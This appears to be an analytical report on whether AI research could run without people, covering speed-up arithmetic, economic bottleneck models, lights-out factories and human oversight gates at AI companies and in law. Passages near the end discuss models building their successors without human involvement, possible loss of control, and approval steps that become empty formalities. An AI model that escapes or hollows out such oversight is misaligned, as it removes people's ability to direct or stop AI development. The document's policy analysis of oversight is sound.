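|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 9 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | No limit |

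If machines are 100 times as fast as people, automating the last 0.1% of the work raises the speed of research from 91 to 100 times the human speed, which a company might hardly notice. If they are 10,000 times as fast, the same step makes research 11 times as fast as it was before. In general, the last step multiplies the speed by f + s(1 − f), where f is the share of the work already automated and s is how many times as fast as people the machines are. The jump is large only when s is so large that people's small share of the work takes up most of the remaining time.

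Automating the last human tasks can add little speed if other delays remain. Suppose 5% of the original time went on waiting for chips to finish training runs, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. Even if machines did everything else instantly, research could go at most 20 times as fast. With people still doing 0.1% of the work, it would go 19.6 times as fast, so automating that work would speed research up by 2%.

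It is unsettled whether compute would have this effect. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered a future in which each employee is replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. The report concluded that compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. Labour and compute are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but they can hardly replace each other in a model that allows for the growing size of the most advanced experiments.

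The human share is also hard to measure. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that published estimates for knowledge work come from studies of how much time people spend now, not how little the work requires. If researchers spend 10% of their time choosing experiments but could choose as well in 1%, the limit on the speed-up is 100-fold, not 10-fold. The gap between the time people spend and the time the work requires may widen as AI takes on more. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the company expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

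### The person who restarts the machine

The speed-up formula assumes that people stay and do their part. It doesn't cover what happens if they leave.

An automated laboratory might run for 100 hours at a time before stopping because of a fault it can't clear. If a technician takes two hours to restart it each time, the laboratory runs for 100 of every 102 hours, or 98% of the time. If no technician is available, it stops permanently at the next fault.

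By most measures her contribution is tiny. In a 40-hour week she could look after about a dozen such laboratories, as long as they didn't all stop at once. If each did the work of 100 researchers, she would supply less than 0.1% of the labour. Automating her job would raise output by only 2%. Yet in a year-long removal test starting just after a restart, the retained rate would be about 0.01.

Suppose engineers upgrade the laboratory so that it can clear 90% of its faults automatically. It then needs the technician only once every 1,000 hours, but r over a year is still only about 0.11. If it can clear 99%, it can run for 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. A one-year test would then show no loss, even though the laboratory would stop permanently nearly two months after the test ended.

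Someone measuring only how fast the laboratory works can ignore the technician, but her role is the first thing to ask about when judging whether the laboratory could carry on without people.

### What economists assume about substitution

In several economic models, a small amount of human work can hold back a large amount of machine work. The models differ mainly in how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

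In a weak-link model, doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another only up to a point. No amount of code can make up for having nobody to choose the experiments. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this idea to research. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, and find that growth can explode only if machines do every task. If the elasticity is exactly 1, automating a large enough share of the tasks is sufficient.

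Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider an economy in which machines do 95% of tasks with infinite productivity and people do the other 5%. Output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so the gain depends heavily on the exact value of σ.

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from automating 95% of tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 times |
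| 0.5 | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 8,000 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 for the economy as a whole, which makes the last 5% of tasks a severe constraint. At 0.5, the limit is the same as the speed-up formula's when f is 95%. At 0.75, the last 5% would matter little, at least until output had grown several thousandfold.

People can also earn a large share of income from a shrinking share of tasks. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People eventually do almost none of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income, because their tasks are essential and the machines' work has become cheap. That economy would look about one-third automated if measured by pay, even though machines do nearly all the tasks.

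The economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory in 1993, naming it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the theory multiplies the qualities of all the tasks to get the quality of the result. Ten tasks done at 90% quality give a result of about 35%, and a single task at zero makes the result worthless. As long as someone does every task, this is more forgiving than a weak-link model, because doubling the quality of one task makes up for halving the quality of another.

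Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between the tasks. Suppose she has five tasks, and a machine takes over four of them at the quality she used to achieve. She can now spend five times as long on the fifth. The model assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, so output is five times what it was. If the machine then takes over the fifth task at her original quality, output falls back to its original level. To raise output, the machine would have to do the fifth task better than a worker who now spends all her time on it, so the last task could be the least attractive to automate.

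The assumption about time is generous, since a researcher who spends a week choosing an experiment won't choose five times as well as one who spends a day. The company also saves her salary only if it automates her last task. Imas argues that employers therefore have a stronger reason to pay to automate a job's one remaining task than to automate one of twenty. A reader of the article concluded that such workers would become more and more valuable until they suddenly weren't needed.

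*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models a laboratory with a fixed budget. The elasticity σ is again below 1, but the laboratory can move money to whichever tasks limit its progress. If machines account for a third of its spending and σ is 0.5, making them infinitely productive at what they already do multiplies progress by only 2.25. Removing the delay from the machines' tasks gives a factor of 1.5, and spending the freed third of the budget on people's tasks gives another 1.5.

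Extending such machines to more tasks speeds up progress much more. If they take over a quarter of the tasks people do, progress can be up to 4 times as fast, and if they take over 90%, up to 225 times as fast. This is far more than the speed-up formula allows, because the laboratory hires more people for the tasks that remain. Hiring helps much more with inspecting a thousand results, which a hundred people can share, than with a single decision about next year's research agenda.

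Benjamin Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific fields that show bottlenecks in all of them, with a typical σ of about 0.5. These estimates come from differences between people in research teams, so they may not hold for AI. But the history of computing gives some support for bottlenecks. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. People still have to decide what to calculate, as Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

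### Uneven abilities

The speed-up formula uses one figure for how fast machines are, but AI is far better than people at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member asked agents to do three pieces of the staff's own work. Anthropic's Claude Code produced a working web page for an economic model with more than forty settings, though many of its predictions were wrong. The agents struggled with the seemingly much simpler task of moving a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. Claude had so much trouble copying the text that it began to read the article one screenshot at a time, and OpenAI's agent copied the text but made up the footnotes.

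In February, METR's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking than for other tasks. A horizon of five hours could shrink to three minutes. Horizons for screen work were doubling about twice a year, so they may be about three times as long by now. The agents METR tested in November still could not design a useful evaluation.

A task that AI does badly can take up most of the total time once AI has to do it alone, even if it takes up little of people's time. Suppose researchers at a company spend 60% of their time coding, 30% analysing results and 10% on screen work. AI codes 1,000 times as fast as people and analyses results 100 times as fast, but takes twice as long to do the screen work. If people keep doing the screen work, the research goes 9.7 times as fast as it would without AI. If AI does everything, it goes 4.9 times as fast.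 The company could do without people today, but it would lose about half its speed. Its r is about 0.5, so it would fail Cotra's 25% test because of screen work, which isn't considered research.

It is hard to predict which weak point will be the last. Epoch AI gives the example of preparing for podcast interviews. If Claude became better than the staff at writing questions, the difficult part would be asking good follow-up questions during the conversation, which nobody had thought of as a separate task. People who say that a job "is just" a list of tasks, and then forecast when AI will do them, are therefore likely to expect full automation too early.

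### Three ways round a gap

A company doesn't always have to wait for AI to get better at the task that holds it back.

*It can redesign the work so that the task is no longer needed.* An agent that can't move an article between two websites doesn't have to if the author writes it in a format both sites can read. The laboratory may not need its technician if two control systems run side by side and each can restart the other.

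Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that a company may do best by giving AI a whole chain of steps, including some that people do better, because this removes handovers. Suppose a person needs twenty minutes to find out what an agent has done, then ten minutes to do the middle step of its work. If the agent does the step itself and its mistakes add fifteen minutes on average, the step takes half as long. They also find that, in practice, AI is more likely to do a step if it does the neighbouring steps.

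Redesigning work to avoid a task fails when the task is the purpose of the work. A company could remove the need to copy footnotes, but it would still have to decide whether a new model is better than the old one. Redesign is also slow when the task is tied to many others. AT&T, the American telephone company, took most of a century to replace its operators with automatic switches because connecting calls affected so much else in the business.

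*It can spend more machine effort on the task.* If an agent succeeds once in ten attempts at $2 each, a success costs $20 on average, which is cheaper than a person who charges $100. If it succeeds once in a hundred, a success costs $200 and the person is cheaper. This approach fails if the agent never succeeds, or if there is no way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. It is also expensive if each attempt is a month-long training run, because the extra attempts take chips away from other experiments.

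*It can train AI for the task.* An event that is rare in one laboratory is common across many, which makes rarity less of an obstacle. A thousand laboratories that each stop every 100 hours would provide about ten examples an hour. But if every stop had a different cause, even thousands of examples might not prepare an agent for the next one. Training is also harder when nobody can score the result reliably, which Epoch AI gives as one reason to expect slower progress in writing than in coding. By the time the training has worked, another task may be holding the research back.

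If none of these options is worth the cost, the company can keep its technician. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that many tasks are better left partly automated. A company may therefore still employ a technician years after it became able to replace her.

### When the threshold is sharp

Gradualists expect AI's share of research to grow with no clear point at which automation becomes full. Whether research speeds up gradually depends on how quickly the last human work is automated. If machines are 10,000 times as fast as people and the human share drops from 0.1% to zero in one step, research suddenly becomes 11 times as fast as it was just before. If the human share instead halves every year, with equally fast machines, the speed-up over research done only by people rises from 909 times to about 1,700, 2,900 and 4,400 in successive years, and levels off near 10,000.

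*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a smooth decline of this kind. In its model, every 1% advance in technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage, so the share keeps shrinking without reaching zero. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) concludes instead that a project ten times as large needs ten times as much human effort, as long as some fixed fraction of decisions is new to the agent. Human effort stops growing with project size only when that fraction reaches zero, with no intermediate stage.

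The last tasks may also be automated all at once. If AI learned to judge its own results reliably, it might take over choosing experiments, reviewing them and deciding when to stop within a few months. Gans and Goldfarb show that companies may adopt automation in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the value of automating the others. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, describe a range of possible patterns, from sudden surges in small groups of tasks to steady improvement across nearly all of them. They are testing AI on more than 3,000 work tasks to see where it falls in that range. The threshold for full automation would be much sharper if AI surged on the last few tasks than if it improved steadily.

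A large jump in speed therefore requires several conditions to hold together:

- Machines are so much faster than people that the remaining human work takes up most of the time.
- Compute doesn't become the bottleneck instead.
- The company can't speed up the remaining work by hiring more people.
- The remaining tasks go together, or the last one goes in a single step.
- AI does those tasks well enough that handing them over doesn't slow the research down.

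If any one of these fails, the change in speed is likely to be gradual or small.

Dependence on people can end suddenly under much weaker conditions. One essential task is enough, if AI can't do it at all and nobody has found a way around it. Until AI can do the task, r is zero in a long enough test. Once AI can do it well, r may be close to 1, even if compute limits the research and the person added only 2% to its speed. The change is gradual if AI does the task badly at first, or if it needs help less and less often, as the laboratory did when it learned to clear its own faults.

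A company's rate of progress may give no warning of such a change. In one simulation based on the past performance of American business, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always keep a few per cent. Growth eventually explodes in the first and slows to a crawl in the second, but the two are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

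## What factories without workers still need people for

For decades, manufacturers have run factories similar to the imaginary laboratory that waits for a technician to restart it. They call these factories "lights-out" because machines that work alone don't need the lights on. They provide the longest record of production that people have called fully automated. They still employ people. One of them employs anywhere from nine to more than 1,500, depending on who counts as part of the factory.

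### FANUC, Philips and Xiaomi

The standard example is FANUC, a Japanese company whose robots help build more robots. Kusuda (2008), in *Direct input and output system*, writes that its factories could run unattended for 720 hours, or 30 days. He largely credits the system that moves materials, since even an excellent robot must stop if the next part doesn't arrive. A 2017 Bloomberg profile, quoted in Slashdot's *The Factory Where Robots Build Robots*, describes robots working in the dark until they run out of storage space. Bloomberg also reported that FANUC had automated about 80% of its assembly work.

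FANUC's own descriptions of its factories are more modest. According to its *Introduction of Factories*, machining can continue without people through nights and weekends, but workers still assemble heavy parts with the help of robots. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant automated "from input to output", but lists visual inspection and screw inspection as continuing challenges. An executive at FANUC's American subsidiary told Design World that the company turns off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights, but at Tsukuba it monitors the temperature to protect people from heatstroke.

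Tilley, of the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that four workers per shift supervise one FANUC plant where robots make robots. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) cites an estimate that FANUC can make 50 robots a day and leave the machines untended for up to 30 days. These reports are compatible if the four workers rarely have to do anything, but the estimate doesn't show that FANUC actually leaves the machines untended for that long. If both sources describe the same plant and it runs three eight-hour shifts, the workers supervise for a total of 96 hours a day, or nearly two hours per robot.

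Markoff (2012), in *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*, found 128 robot arms working three shifts a day, all year round, at the Philips electric shaver factory in Drachten, the Netherlands. Several dozen people worked each shift, about a tenth as many as at a Philips plant in China where workers assembled shavers by hand. Tilley counts only nine production workers at Drachten, presumably because he leaves out everyone who isn't directly on the robots' line. Philips now reports more than 1,500 employees for the whole site, which also develops new products and makes other things besides shavers. Measured against the 128 robots, these counts range from about one person for every 14 robots to more than 11 people for every robot.

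Philips's Drachten site had 1,700 employees in June 2024, according to DutchNews.nl's *Philips to slash Drachten jobs, shift production to Indonesia* (2024). Philips was planning to cut 400 jobs because it was moving production of baby bottles and other products elsewhere, so a shrinking workforce isn't always a sign of automation.

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in Beijing's Changping district in 2024. In a video quoted by New Atlas, its founder, Lei Jun, says the company has automated 100% of the "key processes". *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (Chiang, 2025) reports that Xiaomi also gives an automation rate of 81%. Both figures can be true because Xiaomi decides which processes are key. *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) describes 11 lines running around the clock while people load components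 and move finished phones to packaging. People also supervise and maintain the lines, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*.

Neither Duc nor Chiang gives the number of workers or the longest time the lines have run without them. The output is unclear too. Making a phone every six seconds would produce about 5.3 million a year, but Xiaomi gives the factory's capacity as 10 million, which would require one about every three seconds. Without better figures, nobody can work out how much human labour goes into each phone.

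### The work that remains

Machines have gradually taken over more of the routine upkeep. Mazak, which makes machine tools, installed a lathe with its own robot loader at its British factory and aimed to run it unattended for 720 hours. In *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008), its machining manager, Dave Simkin, remarks that the figure is easy to say until you consider everything that has to last that long. Cutting fluid runs low, tools wear out, and the jaws that grip the metal need changing for some parts. In *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, FANUC explains that it has since automated changing the jaws and supplying the fluid.

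Philips has made it easier to switch products at its Drachten factory, which in 2012 made about 600 models of shaver in a mix that changed almost daily. *Robots Help Philips Shave Assembly Costs* (Sprovieri, 2012) describes feeders that shake loose parts on a tray until a camera finds some lying the right way up for a robot to grasp. To change products, someone pours in different parts and changes the camera's program. Philips wanted a line that could still make shavers in ten years, without knowing what they would look like. Even if the parts change, the line's operational design domain still consists of small, loose parts that a camera can recognise.

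Quality control is harder to automate completely. Xiaomi's machines test the phones, and the company reports that 99% pass. At full capacity, the other 1% would be about 100,000 phones a year. Finding out why a phone failed can take much more judgement than rejecting it, particularly if the cause is a production-line fault that nobody has seen before.

According to Machine Design, staff at Fabco-Air, a manufacturer in Florida, set up and test jobs during the day, then leave the machines to run all night and all weekend. The company still needs people to respond when a machine stops. In the early years, the machine would telephone an employee, who had to get out of bed and restart it. Operators now check an app and decide whether the trip is worth making. If the machine had only two more hours of work to do, they may stay at home.

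People also design the production line, a job none of these companies has handed over to its machines. *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes FANUC's sheet metal factory, which opened in 2000, as the company's "first attempt at full automation". The line handled parts inefficiently and suffered from small stoppages. FANUC changed the layout for a second building in 2011, added more automatic inspections in a third in 2016, and in 2022 began operating a renewed version of the first, designed to run for long hours "with minimal staff".

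### General Motors turns back

Some attempts at full automation went much worse. General Motors (GM) spent tens of billions of dollars in the 1980s, much of it on automated factories, partly because its Japanese competitors could make cars more cheaply. Its Detroit-Hamtramck plant opened in the mid-1980s with 260 robots (Weber 2008, *GM Centennial*). A history of the project from the University of Texas at Austin describes robots that smashed cars, dismembered each other, fitted the wrong parts and sprayed paint everywhere. The computers monitoring the machines produced so much data that workers didn't have time to read it and make adjustments. After a year, the plant was still running at half its capacity.

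GM had planned an even larger change for its next family of cars: replacing the moving assembly line with computer-controlled carriers that would take each car body from one workstation to another. But the carriers and their software weren't ready, and GM returned to a conventional line to avoid falling behind schedule, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*. The newspaper also reported that two of GM's newest and most automated plants employed more people, and were less productive, than many of its American competitors' older factories. GM's most productive American plant was a relatively low-tech joint venture with Toyota.

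GM also tried to build a lights-out axle factory, called Vanguard, in Saginaw, Michigan. It planned to have 42 hourly workers on two shifts and none on the third. *'Learning laboratory' aims to perfect automation concepts* (Kochan, 1988) reported that the machining area was fully operational by April 1988, but that GM had barely begun to get the assembly area working. GM closed the plant in 1992 without reaching its lights-out goal, although other GM factories adopted some of its techniques. In FANUC's factories today, machines similarly cut metal alone at night, but people still help with some of the assembly. A company can therefore automate one stage of production well and still be far from automating the next.

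### Run length and labour per unit

Two measures from factories are also useful for research. One is the longest unattended run, meaning the longest time that production continues at an acceptable quality without anyone intervening. The other is the number of human hours per unit of output:

hours per unit = (all human hours worked at the site) / (units of acceptable output)

A long run is good evidence that machines can deal with ordinary problems. At Tsukuba, for example, when a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again instead of stopping. But the length of a run also depends on supplies. A machine with enough metal for 50 hours could run for 100 with a bigger shelf, without a more capable robot. Run length also doesn't measure the work people do beforehand, such as Fabco-Air's daytime preparation.

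Mazak's factory could be called fully automated if judged only by how long its new cell would run unattended, but not if judged by operator hours across the area. Before Mazak installed the cell, two operators on each of two shifts ran three machines. Afterwards, one operator per shift was enough for the cell and a manually loaded machine. Mazak expected the area's capacity to double if the cell met its target of running unattended for 720 hours, or 30 days. Half as many operator hours would then produce twice as much, so each part would still take a quarter of the labour it took before. Counting maintenance staff and engineers would add to the labour per part.

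The operator was there partly because the second machine made complicated parts whose metal shavings could cause trouble. Since someone had to be nearby anyway, Mazak saw no need to automate that machine. When one task keeps a person on site, a company may leave that person other tasks it might otherwise have automated.

Counting everyone on the site matters because automation can move work from one group of people to another. Robert Lutz, a former executive at GM, Ford and Chrysler, argues that GM replaced line workers with technicians and other support staff who cost more. Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, which quotes him, reports that GM made 11.7 cars per employee in 1986, while Ford made 16.1 and Toyota 57.7.

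These figures probably exaggerate GM's disadvantage, because GM made more than two-thirds of its own parts, and the count leaves out workers at outside suppliers. It would also leave out data contractors if an AI company replaced its employees with them, so a comparison over time needs to include the same kinds of work throughout.

Suppose an AI company has 500 people who each work 160 hours a month, and its models improve by 10 points a month on some benchmark. Each point takes 8,000 hours of human labour. Later, its agents can run experiments for a month without help, and the models improve by 40 points a month with 400 people working the same hours. Each point now takes 1,600 hours. The company could announce full automation because its agents can work alone for a month, but it would still need a fifth as much human labour per point as before.

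Neither measure is enough by itself. Hours per point would also fall if the company progressed faster because it bought more chips, even if AI took over no more of the work. The company can also have a low figure and still depend on people the way the laboratory depends on its technician. A long unattended run would help to rule that out.

### Where research differs from a factory

A factory makes something that people have already designed. Philips's 600 shavers varied, but engineers knew what each one should look like before a robot assembled it. Each research project is more like a new product, with no drawing to check the result against. In 2012, Markoff wrote that robots couldn't yet take on products made in small numbers or many versions, because reprogramming the robots cost too much. AI agents are much easier to switch to new tasks, since people can describe the tasks in ordinary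 language, but it may still be hard to tell whether the agents' results are right.

Research agents might achieve long unattended runs more easily than factories did, at least until the chips they run on need replacing, because they can in principle repair their own code. An agent that finds a fault could rewrite the code, test it, and give the corrected version to a thousand other agents within minutes. A robot can't repair a worn bearing by changing its software. At a Schneider Electric factory in Shanghai, a language model searches past repair records and recommends what to do, but technicians still maintain the equipment. The system has cut maintenance time by 30%, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Schneider Electric Putuo factory boosts efficiency by 82% with AI-human collaboration* (2026). However, a bad repair to shared code could spread as quickly as a good one, whereas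 a worn bearing usually stops only one machine.

The most important difference concerns the design of the production line. FANUC can leave this to engineers and still have robots build robots all night, because the robots are only making more of a known model. The product of AI research is better ways to build AI, so design is part of the work to be automated. A laboratory whose agents ran experiments for a month but left people to redesign the agents would resemble FANUC's factory at night. To automate the rest, it would have to give its agents the kind of design work that FANUC's engineers have been doing on the sheet metal factory since 2000.

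## Human roles kept by choice or by law

FANUC's engineers still design its production lines because its robots can't. But people can also keep a job after machines have become able to do it. Early lifts needed an attendant to stop them level with each floor. Once lifts did this automatically, an attendant might stay because a local law required one or because a hotel thought its guests would like it. You couldn't tell from the number of attendants which lifts still needed one to operate.

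People can remain in AI research because AI can't do the task, because a rule requires a person, or because the company prefers one.

### The lifting test

A company can test whether it keeps a person in a role only because of a rule or preference by asking whether research would slow if the person left. If it would, the person contributes something AI can't replace, so AI can't yet do all the research equally well. If research would continue at the same pace or speed up, the role doesn't count against AI's ability, but it still counts against a claim that the research is automated in practice, because a person is part of it.

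Suppose a company's models improve by 10 points a month on some benchmark, and one employee must approve every large training run. If the company stopped requiring her approval and progress rose to 10.5 points, her role would not be evidence that AI lacked an ability. If progress fell to 8 points because bad runs wasted the company's chips, the company would want to keep her even without the rule.

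The test measures only her net effect. Waiting for her might reduce progress by 0.8 points a month, while catching mistakes adds back 0.3. Progress would then rise by 0.5 points a month without her, even though her judgement is useful. A company also can't decide whether to drop the role from this test alone, because a review that prevents a disaster may be worth having even if it slows progress in every ordinary month.

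If a rule requires people to make a decision, nobody learns how well agents would make it. A company could get some evidence without lifting the rule by having agents record their choice before the person decides.

People often argue about whether AI can do all of the research together with whether it should. Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026), in *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*, write that full automation of discovery is "neither realistic nor desirable as a general model". A system that did the work well would show that full automation is realistic, but wouldn't settle whether it is desirable. The two university leaders also hold that AI can't be the author of a paper, because it can't answer for the consequences. A better model wouldn't change that, so under their rule a person would remain responsible for every paper, however little of the research people did.

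### Decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic reserve

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works "under human supervision" by March 2028, so people will have a role by design even if the company succeeds. For now, its staff set priorities, judge results and decide what to scale up, pause or deploy.

Some of these decisions have a formal procedure. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

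In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how a model moves from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model starts in an isolated research environment, then becomes available for employees' ordinary work, and finally goes to the public. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. The move to ordinary work matters most for research because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

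Some of these roles contribute to the research, while others only control whether it may continue. The last column gives the likely effect of dropping each role today.

| Role | Contributes or gates | If the company dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting research priorities | Contributes | Progress would probably slow |
| Judging ideas and results | Contributes | Progress would probably slow, since agents still need frequent correction |
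| Deciding what to scale up | Both | Nobody would wait for approval, but more compute might go to bad ideas |
| Deciding whether to pause or deploy | Gates | Work would continue through most safety concerns |
| Safety review before wider use | Gates | Staff would get new models sooner |

The first row is based on the assumption that choosing goals is part of research, which some people dispute. Deciding what to scale up is hard to classify because it can involve both research judgment and safety approval. An executive might refuse a training run because the idea is weak or because the model might be dangerous.

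Gates may slow research less than they seem to. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure environments after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but allocation to other models rose by 17%, making up for about 85% of the decline. Lifting the restriction would therefore have freed few chips, though researchers could have used a better model.

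As an experiment, Anthropic waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", his term for models that build their successors, which build their own in turn, without human intervention or understanding. He suggests starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency extend it.

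If Anthropic trained such a model every eight weeks, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of this research a quarter of the time, and a 60-day wait would always keep it out, because its successor would arrive before the wait ended. Under either wait, older agents could continue the research, so a company could comply and still have each generation of AI build the next without human help.

The wait doesn't count against AI's ability, because lifting it would speed up progress. But the wait could delay the arrival of that ability, because models help build better models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that keeping a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Lifland considers both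 figures highly uncertain and recommends a longer wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. If people lost control after six more generations of models, the waits would have given them at most 84 extra days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop building such models altogether, even if its competitors don't. How people use the time also matters, because two weeks of careful testing might reveal a reason to stop that idle waiting would miss.

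### What the EU's oversight rule covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much they must understand.

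For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output. But when AI identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The duty doesn't apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as hiring, education, policing and border control. It will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under certain EU safety laws.

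Even then, Article 14 will hardly affect AI companies' internal research. Improving AI models isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company puts them on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It separately exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development.

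These exemptions may not cover every research agent. A company puts a system into service when it starts using the system itself, and an agent that it also sells to customers doesn't exist solely for research. Writing training code doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk, but also using the agent to evaluate the company's human researchers could, because the list of high-risk uses includes managing workers. Article 14 would then require human oversight of how the agent evaluates staff, which is different from oversight of the research.

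### Whether any law requires a human researcher

No AI law in force in the EU or the United States seems to require a person to take part in a company's AI research or approve its results. OpenAI (2026) published a framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. A company could meet that requirement while AI agents did all the research, if it described and managed the risks.

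China comes closer with its trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023. They require a committee of at least seven members to review some kinds of research, including work on algorithms that can sway public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems for situations that endanger people's safety or health. Some AI research would need the committee's approval, but agents could still do the work between reviews.

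Ordinary company law also preserves some human roles. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic as corporations, requires directors to be human. A company incorporated there can't dismiss everyone, but its directors don't have to do AI research or know anything about it.

Some patent laws require a human inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on two inventions and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that only a human being can be an inventor under American patent law. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about British law in 2023.

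Under US patent law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, not the one who built or tested it. If an AI agent conceived a new training method with no human help, the company that owned the agent couldn't truthfully name an inventor and might get no patent. The company could keep the method secret instead, so a law that accepted AI inventors probably wouldn't change the pace of its research much.

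Patents are poor evidence of who did the inventing, because an application with no human inventor would fail. Every successful application therefore names a person, whether that person had the idea or merely recognised that an agent's idea was good. The requirement could also lead a company to have an employee work out part of an invention just to be able to patent it, even if no human contribution was otherwise needed.

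### Calls for approval and for control

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, opposes any AI that can replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", but it is not a law or a treaty.

Approval and assistance are different requirements. A person who signs off on every new model provides approval, but not necessary assistance if the agents could have built the model without help. The statement is also about what AI is able to do, so taken literally it rules out a company whose AI could continue the research alone, even if the company never lets it. Most of the gates at OpenAI and Anthropic would satisfy only the approval requirement.

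In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on November 30, 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact could permit fully automated research as long as people could still direct or stop it, but that would depend on wording countries have yet to negotiate.

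Some developers have made similar proposals. OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to preserving human control and to deciding when development should slow or stop. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Someone outside a company could then hold up its research without contributing to it.

### An empty signature or the power to stop

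Critics think required approvals can become a formality. An approver may face hundreds of requests a day, know that a refusal would cost millions of dollars, and get her advice from the same AI whose work she is approving. She might not understand that work. If she has never refused a request and nobody expects her to, the rule keeps a person in the process but hardly affects what happens.

The opposing argument is that whoever can stop the work still controls it, even if they do little of it. A bank's board can close the lending department without understanding every loan. Similarly, if agents do all of a company's research and one person can halt it, she decides whether it continues, even if she contributes nothing to its progress.

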